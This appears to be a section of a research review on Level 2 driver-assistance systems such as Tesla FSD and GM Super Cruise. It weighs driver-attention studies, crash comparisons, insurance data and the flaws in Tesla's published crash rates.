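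In their video, steering torque was only loosely related to attention. In 52 percent of the first-stage alerts where the hands were visible, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. In 126 cases the driver stopped the alert with a knee or another part of the body. The first-stage alert was only visual and appeared on the center screen, so it drew drivers' eyes there. Drivers looked toward the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before such an alert and 56 percent of the time while it was showing.

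Stronger measures seemed to work on some drivers. Autopilot slowed down and locked drivers out 16 times during the study, mostly in the first two weeks and only once in the last. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. An average can hide a driver like that, and people who repeatedly ignore warnings may matter most for safety.

None of this is unique to Tesla. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024; published in the Journal of Safety Research in 2025 under another title), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent two Volvo S90 sedans to 29 people for four weeks each. Volvo's Pilot Assist steers and controls speed, and monitors the driver by sensing torque on the steering wheel. The researchers measured how often drivers on limited-access roads were busy with their phones, the car's controls, food, grooming or other objects. Because Volvo updated the software twice during the project, the researchers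 analyzed three groups separately.

| Share of time distracted | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (original software) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (after first update) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (after both updates) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted with it by the end. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The first update had made the automatic steering cut out less often, so group C's behavior fits the vigilance argument that drivers become less watchful when the system runs more smoothly.

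Other explanations are possible. Group C drove about twice as much as either of the other groups, and its training had stressed the system's benefits, whereas the other groups heard more about its limits. The figures for A and B in the last two weeks also come from only 1.0 and 0.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist on. Only group B's excess over manual driving in those weeks was statistically significant. The studies found changes in the same direction, but the exact percentages could easily differ in another sample.

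The AAA Foundation (2023) found a similar delay using a different method, a task that measures drivers' mental effort. At first, people appeared to work harder under Level 2 automation than in manual driving, perhaps because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. After six to eight weeks of practice, their attention had dropped on undemanding roads. This is a problem for the restrained design, because GM and Ford chose to start with such roads.

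### What drivers do when a camera checks their eyes

The largest body of data on gaze monitoring comes from GM and the University of Michigan, which logged Super Cruise use in customers' cars. The first study, *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation* (LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), followed 2,636 Cadillac CT6 sedans for 14 months. Their drivers engaged Super Cruise 304,376 times and covered 1.7 million miles with it. The second study covered 5,829 vehicles and 2.8 million miles, and drivers engaged the system about 422,000 times.

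In the second study, 49 percent of engagements included at least one reminder to pay attention. Drivers dealt with 90 percent of those reminders before the car went on to a takeover request, as LeBlanc and colleagues report. The results from the first study are close. Drivers resolved 91 percent of reminders, and 47 percent of engagements included one. (The summary of the first study gives 57 percent, but that looks like a slip, since its results list 57 percent as the share of engagements in which the driver overrode the steering.)

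These numbers give gaze monitoring some support, since drivers prompted to look up nearly always did so before the warnings escalated. In the first study, the rate of reminders also didn't rise with trip length, which is mildly reassuring given the concern that attention fades on long drives.

In about half of all engagements, the driver looked away from the road long enough to trigger a reminder. In the first study, 32 percent of the vehicles that used Super Cruise locked the driver out of the system at least once for failing to respond to a red alert. A resolved reminder shows only that the driver looked up, not how long they kept watching the road afterward.

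A bigger limitation is that the data on reminders come from Super Cruise's own monitor, which sent them over OnStar. Mueller and colleagues could check Autopilot's alerts against video of the driver's eyes and hands. The Super Cruise studies report no such check, so they can't show how often the camera missed an inattentive driver.

Even attentive drivers who look up may not give the traffic their full attention. In *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied how fourteen drivers responded when a hands-free system switched itself off. Their glances at the road became shorter, and their eyes moved back and forth between the road and the instrument panel, probably to find out what the car was doing.

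A camera doesn't seem to stop people from trusting the car too much. In an IIHS survey reported in Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022), 53 percent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise had the strictest eye monitoring of the three. Its users may have been reassured by how well it worked on the roads it covers, or by being allowed to let go of the wheel, but the survey can't separate these explanations. It also measures what people feel comfortable with, not where they look.

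Letting drivers share the steering might help keep them involved without any monitoring. Some systems, including BlueCruise, let the driver nudge the car within its lane without switching off lane centering. In the versions IIHS tested, Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched it off when the driver steered. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that people whose cars allow shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are stated intentions, so the effect needs to be confirmed on the road.

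### What a count of warnings can show

Tesla's own evidence of attentiveness covers far more driving than any of these studies. In its European dossier, Tesla reports on 513 million lane changes that FSD (Supervised) made in North America. In the seven seconds before the lane change, a driver-monitoring warning appeared 2.5 percent of the time and a request to look at the road 0.6 percent of the time. Tesla says this demonstrates "high driver attentiveness".

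A car gives a warning only if the driver's attention lapses, the monitor detects the lapse, and the lapse lasts longer than the software allows, so rare warnings don't by themselves show that drivers were attentive. If drivers in each of two cars had 100 similar lapses, and one monitor detected 80 while the other detected 20, the second car would give a quarter as many warnings under the same time limit. Its drivers would seem four times as attentive. A car with no monitor would give no warnings, however inattentive its driver was.

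Drivers can be distracted without triggering more warnings. The driver in the NTSB's investigation could have stared at the phone for miles without adding to Ford's count of warnings. In Mueller and colleagues' study, drivers spent more time on other activities, yet escalated alerts fell by almost two-thirds because the drivers had learned when to respond. Judged by escalated alerts alone, they would have seemed to be getting more careful.

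Warning rates from different companies aren't directly comparable. Super Cruise's 49 percent is the share of engagements with a warning, while Tesla's 2.5 percent is the share of seven-second windows with one. An average engagement in the second Super Cruise study lasted 6.7 miles, or roughly six minutes at highway speed. One warning in half of those engagements works out to a warning in about 1 percent of seven-second windows, and somewhat more if drivers often got several. By this rough conversion, the two systems' warning rates are of the same order of magnitude. Their monitors differ, however, so similar rates don't show that their drivers are equally attentive.

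Drivers may also be more attentive just before a lane change than in the middle of a long straight, because noticing the car signal gives them a reason to look up. The 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes that followed a warning also amounts to about 13 million, which matters because Tesla wants permission in Europe for its system to start maneuvers even after a warning.

Two other figures in the dossier have similar problems. Tesla reports that more than 90 percent of drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the screen before the car crossed the lane line, but the drivers were in engineering vehicles in Europe, not customers' cars. It also reports 67 percent fewer fatigue events on highways with FSD (Supervised) than in manual driving with active safety features. Tesla says its drowsiness warning uses the cabin camera and responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include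 things like drifting in the lane, they would be rarer when the software steers, however tired the driver is.

In a better test, researchers would film a random sample of drivers using FSD (Supervised). Reviewers would then record where the drivers were looking, without knowing when warnings appeared. Tesla could use the results to report how many lapses its camera missed. The same test would be as useful for Super Cruise and BlueCruise.

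### From attention to crashes

Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research linking longer periods of looking away to a higher crash risk, so it is reasonable to expect that drivers who look away less will crash less. But much of that link comes from ordinary driving, where the car drifts if nobody steers it. A Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane, so a three-second glance away is usually harmless unless it coincides with something the system can't handle. The studies of glances and reminders are therefore evidence about how likely the driver is to miss an error, but not about how often the system makes one.

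The Super Cruise studies contain some safety data. In the first, cars were 1.7 times as likely to brake hard in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control alone as with Super Cruise. In the second, which compared drives on matched stretches of road in mostly free-flowing traffic, LeBlanc and colleagues found 37 percent fewer hard-braking events with Super Cruise engaged. Less hard braking might mean fewer emergencies. However, the first analysis left out any braking after Super Cruise had disengaged, so it would not count a driver who took over at the last second and braked hard.

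Neither study recorded an automatic crash notification while Super Cruise was engaged. Over a combined 4.5 million miles, a count of zero is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one notification every 1.5 million miles. The first study also recorded no notifications in the fleet's other motorway driving or in a comparison group of CT6s without Super Cruise, so it was too small to show whether the system's crash record differs from that of people driving themselves.

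## Crash comparisons of cars with and without hands-free systems

Researchers can measure safety more directly by comparing the crashes of cars with a hands-free system to those of similar cars without one. The main study of this kind on Super Cruise included too few crashes to support more than a few firm conclusions. Larger studies cover hands-on systems from other makers, or features such as automatic emergency braking.

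### How the comparison works

Police reports record crashes but not how far each car was driven, so researchers need another way to measure exposure. One method, called quasi-induced exposure, is to count a second kind of crash that the system should not affect. For example, other drivers run into the back of a car whether or not it can steer itself, so the number of these crashes should rise and fall with the amount of driving.

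As an invented example, suppose cars with lane centering had 30 lane-departure crashes and were hit from behind 100 times, while similar cars without it had 400 lane-departure crashes and were hit from behind 1,000 times. The ratios of lane-departure crashes to hits from behind are 0.30 and 0.40. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.75, or roughly 25 percent fewer lane-departure crashes in the equipped cars.

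The main weakness is that this method counts all driving by equipped cars, including miles driven with the system off. Suppose drivers use the system for a share *u* of their miles, and the crash rate with it on is *r* times the rate with it off. If drivers switch it on regardless of how risky the road is, the odds ratio for equipped cars should be about:

1 + *u* × (*r* − 1)

In the first telematics study of Super Cruise, drivers used the system for about 18 percent of their distance on compatible motorways. At that level of use, the odds ratio would be 0.82 if the system prevented every relevant crash while engaged, 0.96 if it prevented a fifth of them, and only 1.18 if it doubled the crash rate. The method can therefore easily fail to detect a benefit or a harm.

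The control crashes can also bias the comparison. Super Cruise drivers braked hard less often in the telematics studies. If other drivers therefore hit them from behind less often, the control count will be too low and Super Cruise will look worse than it is.

### The 2022 study of Super Cruise

*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) used this method on Cadillacs. GM sponsored the study and employed three of its five authors. The other two worked at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI).

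Super Cruise cars were compared with Cadillacs that had the same emergency braking, lane-keeping and blind-spot features but no Super Cruise. Without that match, the reduction in crashes due to the other features would have been attributed to Super Cruise.

Police reports from 12 states included 2,351 crashes with a usable location. Only 276 were relevant or control crashes on roads where Super Cruise works, and 18 of those involved a car equipped with it (17 CT6 sedans and one Escalade). The comparison group was mostly large SUVs, with 233 Escalades and 25 CT6s. The statistical analysis adjusted for differences between the CT6 and the Escalade, but the CT6 data consisted of only 17 crashes involving equipped cars and 25 involving unequipped cars.

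Leslie and colleagues estimated odds ratios for two kinds of crash on compatible roads, using three control groups. Brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Control crashes | Sideswipes between cars going the same way | Running into the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind, any road | 1.58 (0.69–3.61) | 0.59 (0.13–2.60) |
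| Hit from behind, compatible roads | 1.85 (0.63–5.44) | 0.60 (0.11–3.21) |
| Same kind of crash, other roads | 1.07 (0.45–2.58) | 0.57 (0.12–2.74) |

None of these results was statistically significant. Super Cruise may not explain the higher sideswipe estimates, because the last row suggests that the cars equipped with it also had more sideswipes on other roads, where the system could not have been on. The definition also included sideswipes in which the other driver drifted into the Cadillac. The estimates for running into the vehicle ahead point to fewer crashes, but their intervals run from a reduction of almost 90 percent to a threefold increase.

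A simpler test compared the share of crashes involving Super Cruise cars with their share of the fleet, weighted by how long the cars had been on the road. Super Cruise cars made up 34 percent of the CT6 fleet by this measure but were involved in 7 of its 12 sideswipes, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). If one more of the 12 had involved a Super Cruise car, the difference would have been statistically significant, at about p = 0.03.

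Leslie and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in relevant crash risk, but they warned that this did not mean there was "no effect".

### How large an effect the study could have missed

Leslie and colleagues ran one test that accounted for whether Super Cruise was on. Of the 18 crashes involving equipped cars, 11 were of a relevant type. GM looked up the system's status in its own records but found no trip at the reported time for three of the 11. Of the remaining eight, one happened during or near a period of hands-free driving.

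In that crash, the driver had been alternating between Super Cruise and manual steering for several miles. Super Cruise then went into a degraded state, and the car hit the vehicle ahead near that point. The records don't establish what part Super Cruise played, if any. The crash didn't trigger an automatic crash notification, so the lack of notifications in the telematics studies doesn't mean there were no crashes.

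One of the eight crashes, or 12.5 percent, happened with Super Cruise on, slightly below the 18 percent of driving done with it on. If Super Cruise had no effect, the expected number of crashes with it on would be 1.4, and there would be a 20 percent chance of seeing none. The test therefore could not have shown a benefit even if Super Cruise prevented every crash.

Super Cruise was on in one of the eight crashes and for 18 percent of the driving. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for its share of crashes is 0.3 to 53 percent, so the crash rate with Super Cruise on could have been anywhere from almost zero to about five times the rate with it off. The study rules out a much larger increase in these crashes, but not a doubling or tripling.

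The comparison with unequipped cars needs far more data than the 73 relevant crashes in the largest test by Leslie and colleagues. They calculated that it would take 14,542 such crashes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a system that prevents a fifth of them while engaged, if drivers used it for 20 percent of their miles and a quarter of the fleet had it.

### Hands-on systems from Nissan and BMW

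Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, analyzed more crashes, but studied older systems that required hands on the wheel and had no geofence. Her results are therefore evidence about Level 2 driving in general, and don't show the effect of hands-free driving or geofencing. IIHS, where she works, paid for the study.

Cicchino used police reports from 17 states and estimated mileage from odometer readings. She examined Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, some with BMW's Driving Assistant Plus. She adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year.

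She compared Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only emergency braking, for rear-end crashes, or only lane-departure prevention, for lane-departure crashes. The table gives incidence rate ratios, which are the crash rate with ProPILOT Assist divided by the rate without it, so a ratio below 1 means fewer crashes per mile with ProPILOT Assist.

| Nissan Rogue crashes | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
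|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

Cicchino suspected that better headlights or more careful buyers might explain the lower crash rates of cars with ProPILOT Assist. Their rate of these crashes was about a quarter lower on highways, but the difference was even larger on slow roads, where drivers would seldom have used the system and where its lane centering worked only behind another vehicle. The difference in lane departures was also larger in the dark than in daylight.

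Cicchino's check on slow roads is also limited, because she knew how far the cars had been driven but not on which roads. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on highways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they spent less time there. Their extra time on highways would also hide part of any real benefit there. Her results therefore cast doubt on the apparent benefit but don't show that there was none.

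BMW's system showed no clear benefit in highway lane-departure crashes. Cars with it had an incidence rate ratio of 0.89 (0.68–1.17) compared with cars that had only lane-departure prevention. Cicchino didn't analyze the BMWs' rear-end crashes because BMW fitted a better emergency braking system to cars with adaptive cruise control. On some models, emergency braking worked only up to 35 mph without adaptive cruise control and at all speeds with it. In a simple comparison, crashes prevented by the better emergency braking would have counted as a benefit of the driving automation.

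Cicchino concluded that partial automation should count as a convenience feature until there is strong evidence that it prevents crashes. GM has described Super Cruise similarly.

Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, estimated that systems limited to interstates could address only 6 percent of US crashes and 7 percent of deaths. Super Cruise could address a larger share because its map also covers other roads, but automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already prevent some of the same crashes.

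### Insurance claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS and also funded by insurers, compares how often owners of different cars file insurance claims. According to IIHS, HLDI's data come from companies that insure 85 percent of US private passenger vehicles. The data don't include the type of road or whether automation was on, so parking-lot scrapes and other minor accidents make any benefit on highways harder to detect.

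HLDI's results for the Nissan and BMW systems agree with Cicchino's cautious conclusion. She reports that Rogues with emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that adding ProPILOT Assist didn't reduce claims further. BMWs with emergency braking had 13 percent fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. Driving Assistant Plus, which added lane centering, didn't reduce them further.

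Tesla added Autopilot through software updates to cars people already owned, so the same cars could be compared before and after. This removes many differences between owners. In a 2017 study of Model S cars, HLDI found that collision claims, which cover damage to the insured car, were 13 percent less frequent after Autopilot arrived. But Tesla had added other features in the same period, including side-collision avoidance, and HLDI couldn't tell which software each car was running.

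In its 2018 summary of the Tesla claims, IIHS noted that adding Autopilot had lowered only collision claims. If Autopilot had prevented many crashes into the car ahead, claims for damage to other people's cars should have fallen too.

An earlier, much more favorable estimate came in 2017, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reported that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla added Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature. Quality Control Systems Corporation disputed that estimate in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), so the estimate is poor evidence that Autopilot is safe.

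Anyone comparing Teslas with other makes also has to separate the effect of the software from the effect of how Tesla owners drive. HLDI (2016) found that the Model S had 37 percent more collision claims than comparable conventional cars after adjusting for mileage, and suggested that its owners might drive differently.

HLDI has also analyzed claims for the Cadillac CT6's "Super Cruise bundle" and for the 2019 Tesla Model 3. Neither analysis isolates hands-free driving, because the first covers a package of features and the second compares Teslas with other midsize luxury cars. Moore's review of HLDI's work on partial automation includes no analysis of BlueCruise.

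### Why emergency features have clearer results

GM and UMTRI have much stronger evidence for features that step in briefly to prevent a crash. In May 2026 they released results from about 12 million GM vehicles, model years 2020 to 2024, and more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states. According to UMTRI, the main reductions in injury crashes were:

- 57 percent fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead with automatic emergency braking
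- 35 percent fewer crashes into pedestrians with front pedestrian braking
- 14 percent fewer single-vehicle road departures with lane keeping

The researchers again used control crashes, such as being hit from behind, to adjust for differences in exposure. GM supplied the list of features on each vehicle (GM, 2026), and UMTRI says it made the estimates independently. The two organizations have close ties, though. Ray Kiefer, who co-wrote the 2022 study as a GM employee, now speaks for the research as an UMTRI scientist.

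These results don't measure the effect of Super Cruise. Automatic emergency braking acts briefly when a collision seems imminent, and lane keeping nudges a drifting car back but leaves the driver to steer. Super Cruise steers for miles at a time and may change how closely the driver watches the road. Cars with Super Cruise have both of the other features, but so do cars without it, such as the much cheaper Chevrolet Trax.

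Emergency features are also easier to study because they are nearly always on. In the dealership checks that Moore describes, 93 percent of cars had front crash prevention switched on, whereas drivers used Super Cruise for 18 percent of compatible miles. Comparing cars with and without the braking system therefore captures nearly all of its effect.

Cicchino's findings make the 2026 results more credible. Insurers funded her study instead of GM, and she compared crashes per mile instead of using control crashes. She found that Rogues with emergency braking had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes on limited-access roads than Rogues without it. Her estimated reductions from lane-departure prevention, 9 percent for BMW and 11 percent for Nissan, were also close to GM's 14 percent, though neither was statistically significant. These methods can detect a real effect when there are enough crashes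 and drivers leave the feature on.

### What a better study would need

No crash study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate hands-free driving. *Rise of the machines*, a recent IIHS study, compares human drivers with Level 4 cars, which drive themselves without a human supervisor. A third telematics study of Super Cruise was only scheduled at the time of a presentation for SAE International. It would cover 10,000 cars from model year 2025 and include undivided roads.

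GM could now support a much stronger crash study. The 2022 study found 141 crashed cars with Super Cruise, and GM has since put the system in nearly 750,000 vehicles. If GM also disclosed whether Super Cruise was on in each crash, researchers would need far fewer crashes than they need to compare equipped and unequipped cars. With the system on for 18 percent of miles, they would need about 1,200 relevant crashes for an 80 percent chance of detecting a crash rate 20 percent lower with Super Cruise on, and about 150 for the same chance of detecting a rate 50 percent lower.

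Researchers would still have to compare driving in similar conditions, because drivers tend to engage Super Cruise in lighter traffic, as Leslie and colleagues note. The comparison would also have to account for the smaller road network on which older cars can use the system.

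## Tesla's crash rates per mile and what they can show

Tesla publishes the only large set of crash rates for a Level 2 system. In November 2025, its safety page listed about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD (Supervised) and about 700,000 for the average US driver, according to *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. By spring 2026, the figures were 5.3 million with FSD and 660,000 for the average driver, according to Electrek. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave an FSD figure of 5.5 million in July. In November, Tesla claimed nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026).

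These figures compare new Teslas with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old. Tesla also publishes rates for its own cars in manual driving, and its European dossier breaks them down by type of road. Those rates are much more useful, though they still don't isolate the effect of the software.

### What Tesla counts as a major collision

Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. It calls a collision minor if no such restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

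The US benchmark covers a broader set of crashes. According to the method note for its safety page, Tesla starts with a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. It counts all the vehicles involved in those crashes and compares the total with the miles driven by all US vehicles. The result is nearly 5 million "major collisions" in 3.3 trillion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The total can include cars whose airbags did not go off and cars that did not need a tow.

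In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag deployments. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation, says Tesla's methods inflated its statistics by a factor of three.

Some errors instead make the average US driver look safer, such as leaving out crashes that are not reported to the police. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that these make up 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage.

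Tesla's highway benchmark is weaker than its overall one because it relies partly on Tesla's own data. The federal data don't divide crashes and miles between highways and other roads in a way that matches Tesla's road categories, so Tesla calculated the "U.S. average" for highways using the split it found in its own manually driven cars.

Much of the advantage Tesla claims for FSD is also present with FSD switched off. Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, went about 2.2 million miles per major collision, 3.3 times the US benchmark. Teslas using FSD went 5.3 million miles, 2.4 times as far as those driven manually. Multiplied together, these factors give the eightfold advantage that Tesla's page implied in spring 2026, but only the factor of 2.4 can reflect the difference between driving with FSD and without it.

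### How the mix of roads lowers a crash rate

Tesla's European dossier uses North American data from January to October 2025. Its FSD figures include only cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's computer and cameras. These cars drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD on, 1.2 billion of them on highways. Tesla says it spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including whether it had assigned each crash to the right kind of driving.

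The table compares major collisions per million miles in Teslas with FSD on and in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The last column gives the incidence rate ratio with its 95 percent confidence interval. Urban collectors are the main streets within a town, and local roads are mostly residential.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions (rate) | Manual collisions (rate) | Ratio |
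|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 142 (0.118) | 2,430 (0.213) | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 29 (0.144) | 1,153 (0.459) | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 162 (0.383) | 6,275 (0.760) | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 49 (0.597) | 2,810 (0.999) | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 382 (0.200) | 12,668 (0.507) | 0.39 |

The ratio for all roads is misleading because drivers use FSD more on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Suppose people drive Teslas manually for 100 million miles, 46 million on highways and 54 million on other roads. At Tesla's manual rates of 0.213 and 0.754 major collisions per million miles, they would have about 51 major collisions. If they instead drove 63 million miles on highways and 37 million elsewhere, the same proportions as FSD users, they would have about 41. Their crash rate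 would fall by 18 percent even though they were driving no better.

When all four road classes are included, the drop is 22 percent, because FSD also drives a smaller share of its miles on local roads, which have the highest crash rate.

Comparing rates within each road class removes this effect. At the manual rate for each class, FSD's miles would have produced about 750 major collisions. The actual number was 382, about 49 percent fewer. The difference in road mix therefore explains part of the 61 percent gap in the raw rates.

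In the dossier, Tesla also defines highways as limited-access motorways and freeways, which settles what the term means in the public figures. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of the November 2025 safety report, Koopman warned that Tesla had not defined "highway" clearly and that ordinary state highways can be several times as deadly as interstates.

### What happened with the Autopilot figures

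Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for Autopilot in 2018, without breaking them down by type of road. InsideEVs reports that the first figures were one crash per 3.35 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.92 million without it. By the first quarter of 2025, the figures were one crash per 7.44 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.51 million without it.

Tesla revised its past safety reports in January 2023. It said it was removing duplicates and events in which no restraint had deployed. It also merged two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features, into one. In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (2024), civil engineer Noah Goodall compared the old and new figures and found changes that Tesla's explanation didn't easily account for.

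Autopilot's own crash rate fell by only 3.6 percent on average, while the manual rate used for comparison changed more. The new manual rate combines driving with and without safety features, so it should lie between the two original rates, but in 8 of 11 quarters it was higher than both. In the first quarter of 2020 it was between them, but so close to the rate without safety features that cars would have had to drive about six times as far without the features as with them. That is hard to believe, because Tesla's automatic emergency braking switches itself back on at the start of every drive.

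The revision made Autopilot look much safer compared with manual driving. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 in manual driving with active safety features, so Autopilot's rate was 51 percent lower. The revised figures were 21.6 and 101.6, which made it 79 percent lower. Goodall considered several explanations for the change, including an unusual way of classifying safety features and missing data, but couldn't tell which was right.

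Even Autopilot's original advantage may have come mostly from the roads where it was used. Goodall notes that drivers used Autopilot almost exclusively on freeways until November 2022, while the manual figures covered every road. In Tesla's 2025 data, the manual crash rate on highways is 58 percent below the manual rate for all roads. If the gap was roughly the same in early 2021, a highway-only system with no effect on safety would have shown a larger advantage than Autopilot did in Tesla's original figures for that period. Goodall has also used studies of everyday driving to adjust Autopilot's crash rates for the types of road it was used on.

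According to *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, Goodall said in 2025 that FSD appeared on the surface to be doing "fairly well", but that he put "very little faith" in the numbers because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions. The European dossier improves on the Autopilot reports because Tesla published raw counts and mileage in it, and a regulator was involved in checking them. Outside researchers still can't inspect individual crashes.

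### Differences that remain on the same kind of road

Tesla's comparison does not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, such as merging into heavy traffic. Tesla says such factors could influence when drivers choose FSD, and that readers should treat the results as associations, not causal estimates. In its method note for the public, Tesla is less cautious and calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

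An invented example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose people drive 100 million miles on one class of road. They crash 0.1 times per million miles on 90 million easy miles, and once per million miles on 10 million hard miles, in rain or dense traffic. The system changes neither rate, but drivers use it for 50 million of the easy miles and none of the hard ones.

With the system on, drivers have 5 crashes in 50 million miles. In manual driving, they have 14 over the same distance, with 4 on the remaining easy miles and 10 on the hard ones. The crash rate with the system on is 0.36 times the manual rate, so a system that does nothing appears to prevent almost two-thirds of crashes.

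Real drivers don't divide their miles so neatly, but Koopman gives a reason to expect some division of this kind. FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people, so those riskier miles count as manual.

Tesla reports that its manually driven cars with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million miles on European highways, 45 percent below the North American manual rate. The rate for FSD on North American highways was 0.118, also 45 percent below the manual rate there. The European cars were similar and were not using FSD, so differences in traffic, roads and drivers could produce a gap of this size, although differences within one region may well be smaller.

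The cars and owners differ too. All the FSD miles come from Hardware 4 cars, while the manual group isn't limited to them, and Koopman notes that people who pay for FSD may drive differently from those who don't.

In one study, Tesla compared lane changes in better-matched groups, both made up of Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. There were 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD, a rate 99 percent lower than the 528 in 106 million manual ones.

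That result looks almost too good compared with the one for highways as a whole, where minor collisions were 52 percent less frequent with FSD. Matching cars and owners doesn't remove differences in driving situations. FSD may change lanes mostly when there is plenty of room, while people sometimes have to squeeze in or swerve. The lane-change figure also depends on how Tesla classifies a lane change that the driver takes over halfway through.

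### Drivers who take over before a crash

When drivers take over from FSD, they prevent crashes that the software would have caused. If a crash still happens, it may be counted under manual driving instead of FSD.

Suppose FSD enters the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later. Tesla counts that as a manual crash because FSD had been off for more than five seconds. Koopman and the senators point out that NHTSA uses a 30-second window in its crash-reporting order, and they argue that Tesla's shorter window hides some of FSD's mistakes. Tesla replies that five seconds is enough time for drivers to recognize a hazard and take control.

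A 30-second window would include more of those mistakes, but also more crashes unrelated to the system, because a car at 70 mph travels more than half a mile in that time. Tesla could settle much of the argument by publishing its rates with both windows.

Koopman also says that Tesla received no data from several fatal crashes because the crashes destroyed the cars' communications equipment. The missing data makes Tesla's figures look better against the US benchmark. It matters less when comparing FSD with manual driving in Teslas, since a severe crash can destroy the equipment in either case. Tesla similarly calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one.

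Missing or misattributed crashes would have to be very common to explain the whole difference. Matching the manual rate on the same mix of roads would take about 370 more FSD crashes, nearly as many as Tesla recorded. Drivers' choice of easier conditions for FSD more plausibly explains a large part of the gap.

Tesla's tests in six European cities show how much the driver contributes. Trained drivers repeated fixed routes that Tesla had chosen for their difficulty, and a test counted as failed if the driver had to step in. FSD passed about 99 percent of more than 230,000 tests, with no safety-critical events, but only 93 percent of those at stop signs. The total was so large because one drive contained hundreds of tests.

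The failures total 2,267 over roughly 14,200 miles, a distance calculated from the length of each route and the number of times Tesla drove it. If each failure was a separate intervention, the driver stepped in about every six miles. However, a single intervention may have counted as a failure in more than one test, and ordinary roads are easier than the test routes. A system can need frequent help and still have very few crashes, because the crash rate measures the software and driver together.

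Carrier Management (2026) reprinted Reuters interviews with former Tesla employees who labeled video from the cars. Seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Their accounts confirm that the software makes serious mistakes but can't show how often, because people who review failures for a living see far more of them than a typical driver does.

### Whether FSD is getting safer

If fleet learning works as Tesla says, FSD's crash rate should keep falling, especially off the highway. From 2024 to 2025, major collisions per mile fell by 43 percent on urban collectors. They fell by similar amounts on arterials and local roads, but there were too few crashes to rule out chance. Minor collisions per mile fell by a statistically significant 40 to 43 percent on all three road types. On highways, neither rate changed significantly.

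The improvement in FSD's crash rate looks more like a single drop than a steady decline. On all non-highway roads combined, FSD had 0.58 major collisions per million miles in the 2024 data and 0.34 in 2025. Tesla released version 13 between the two periods. The rates for the first three quarters of 2025 were 0.32, 0.39 and 0.33, and the rate for October was 0.32. FSD's mileage grew rapidly over those months, but its crash rate showed no clear further drop.

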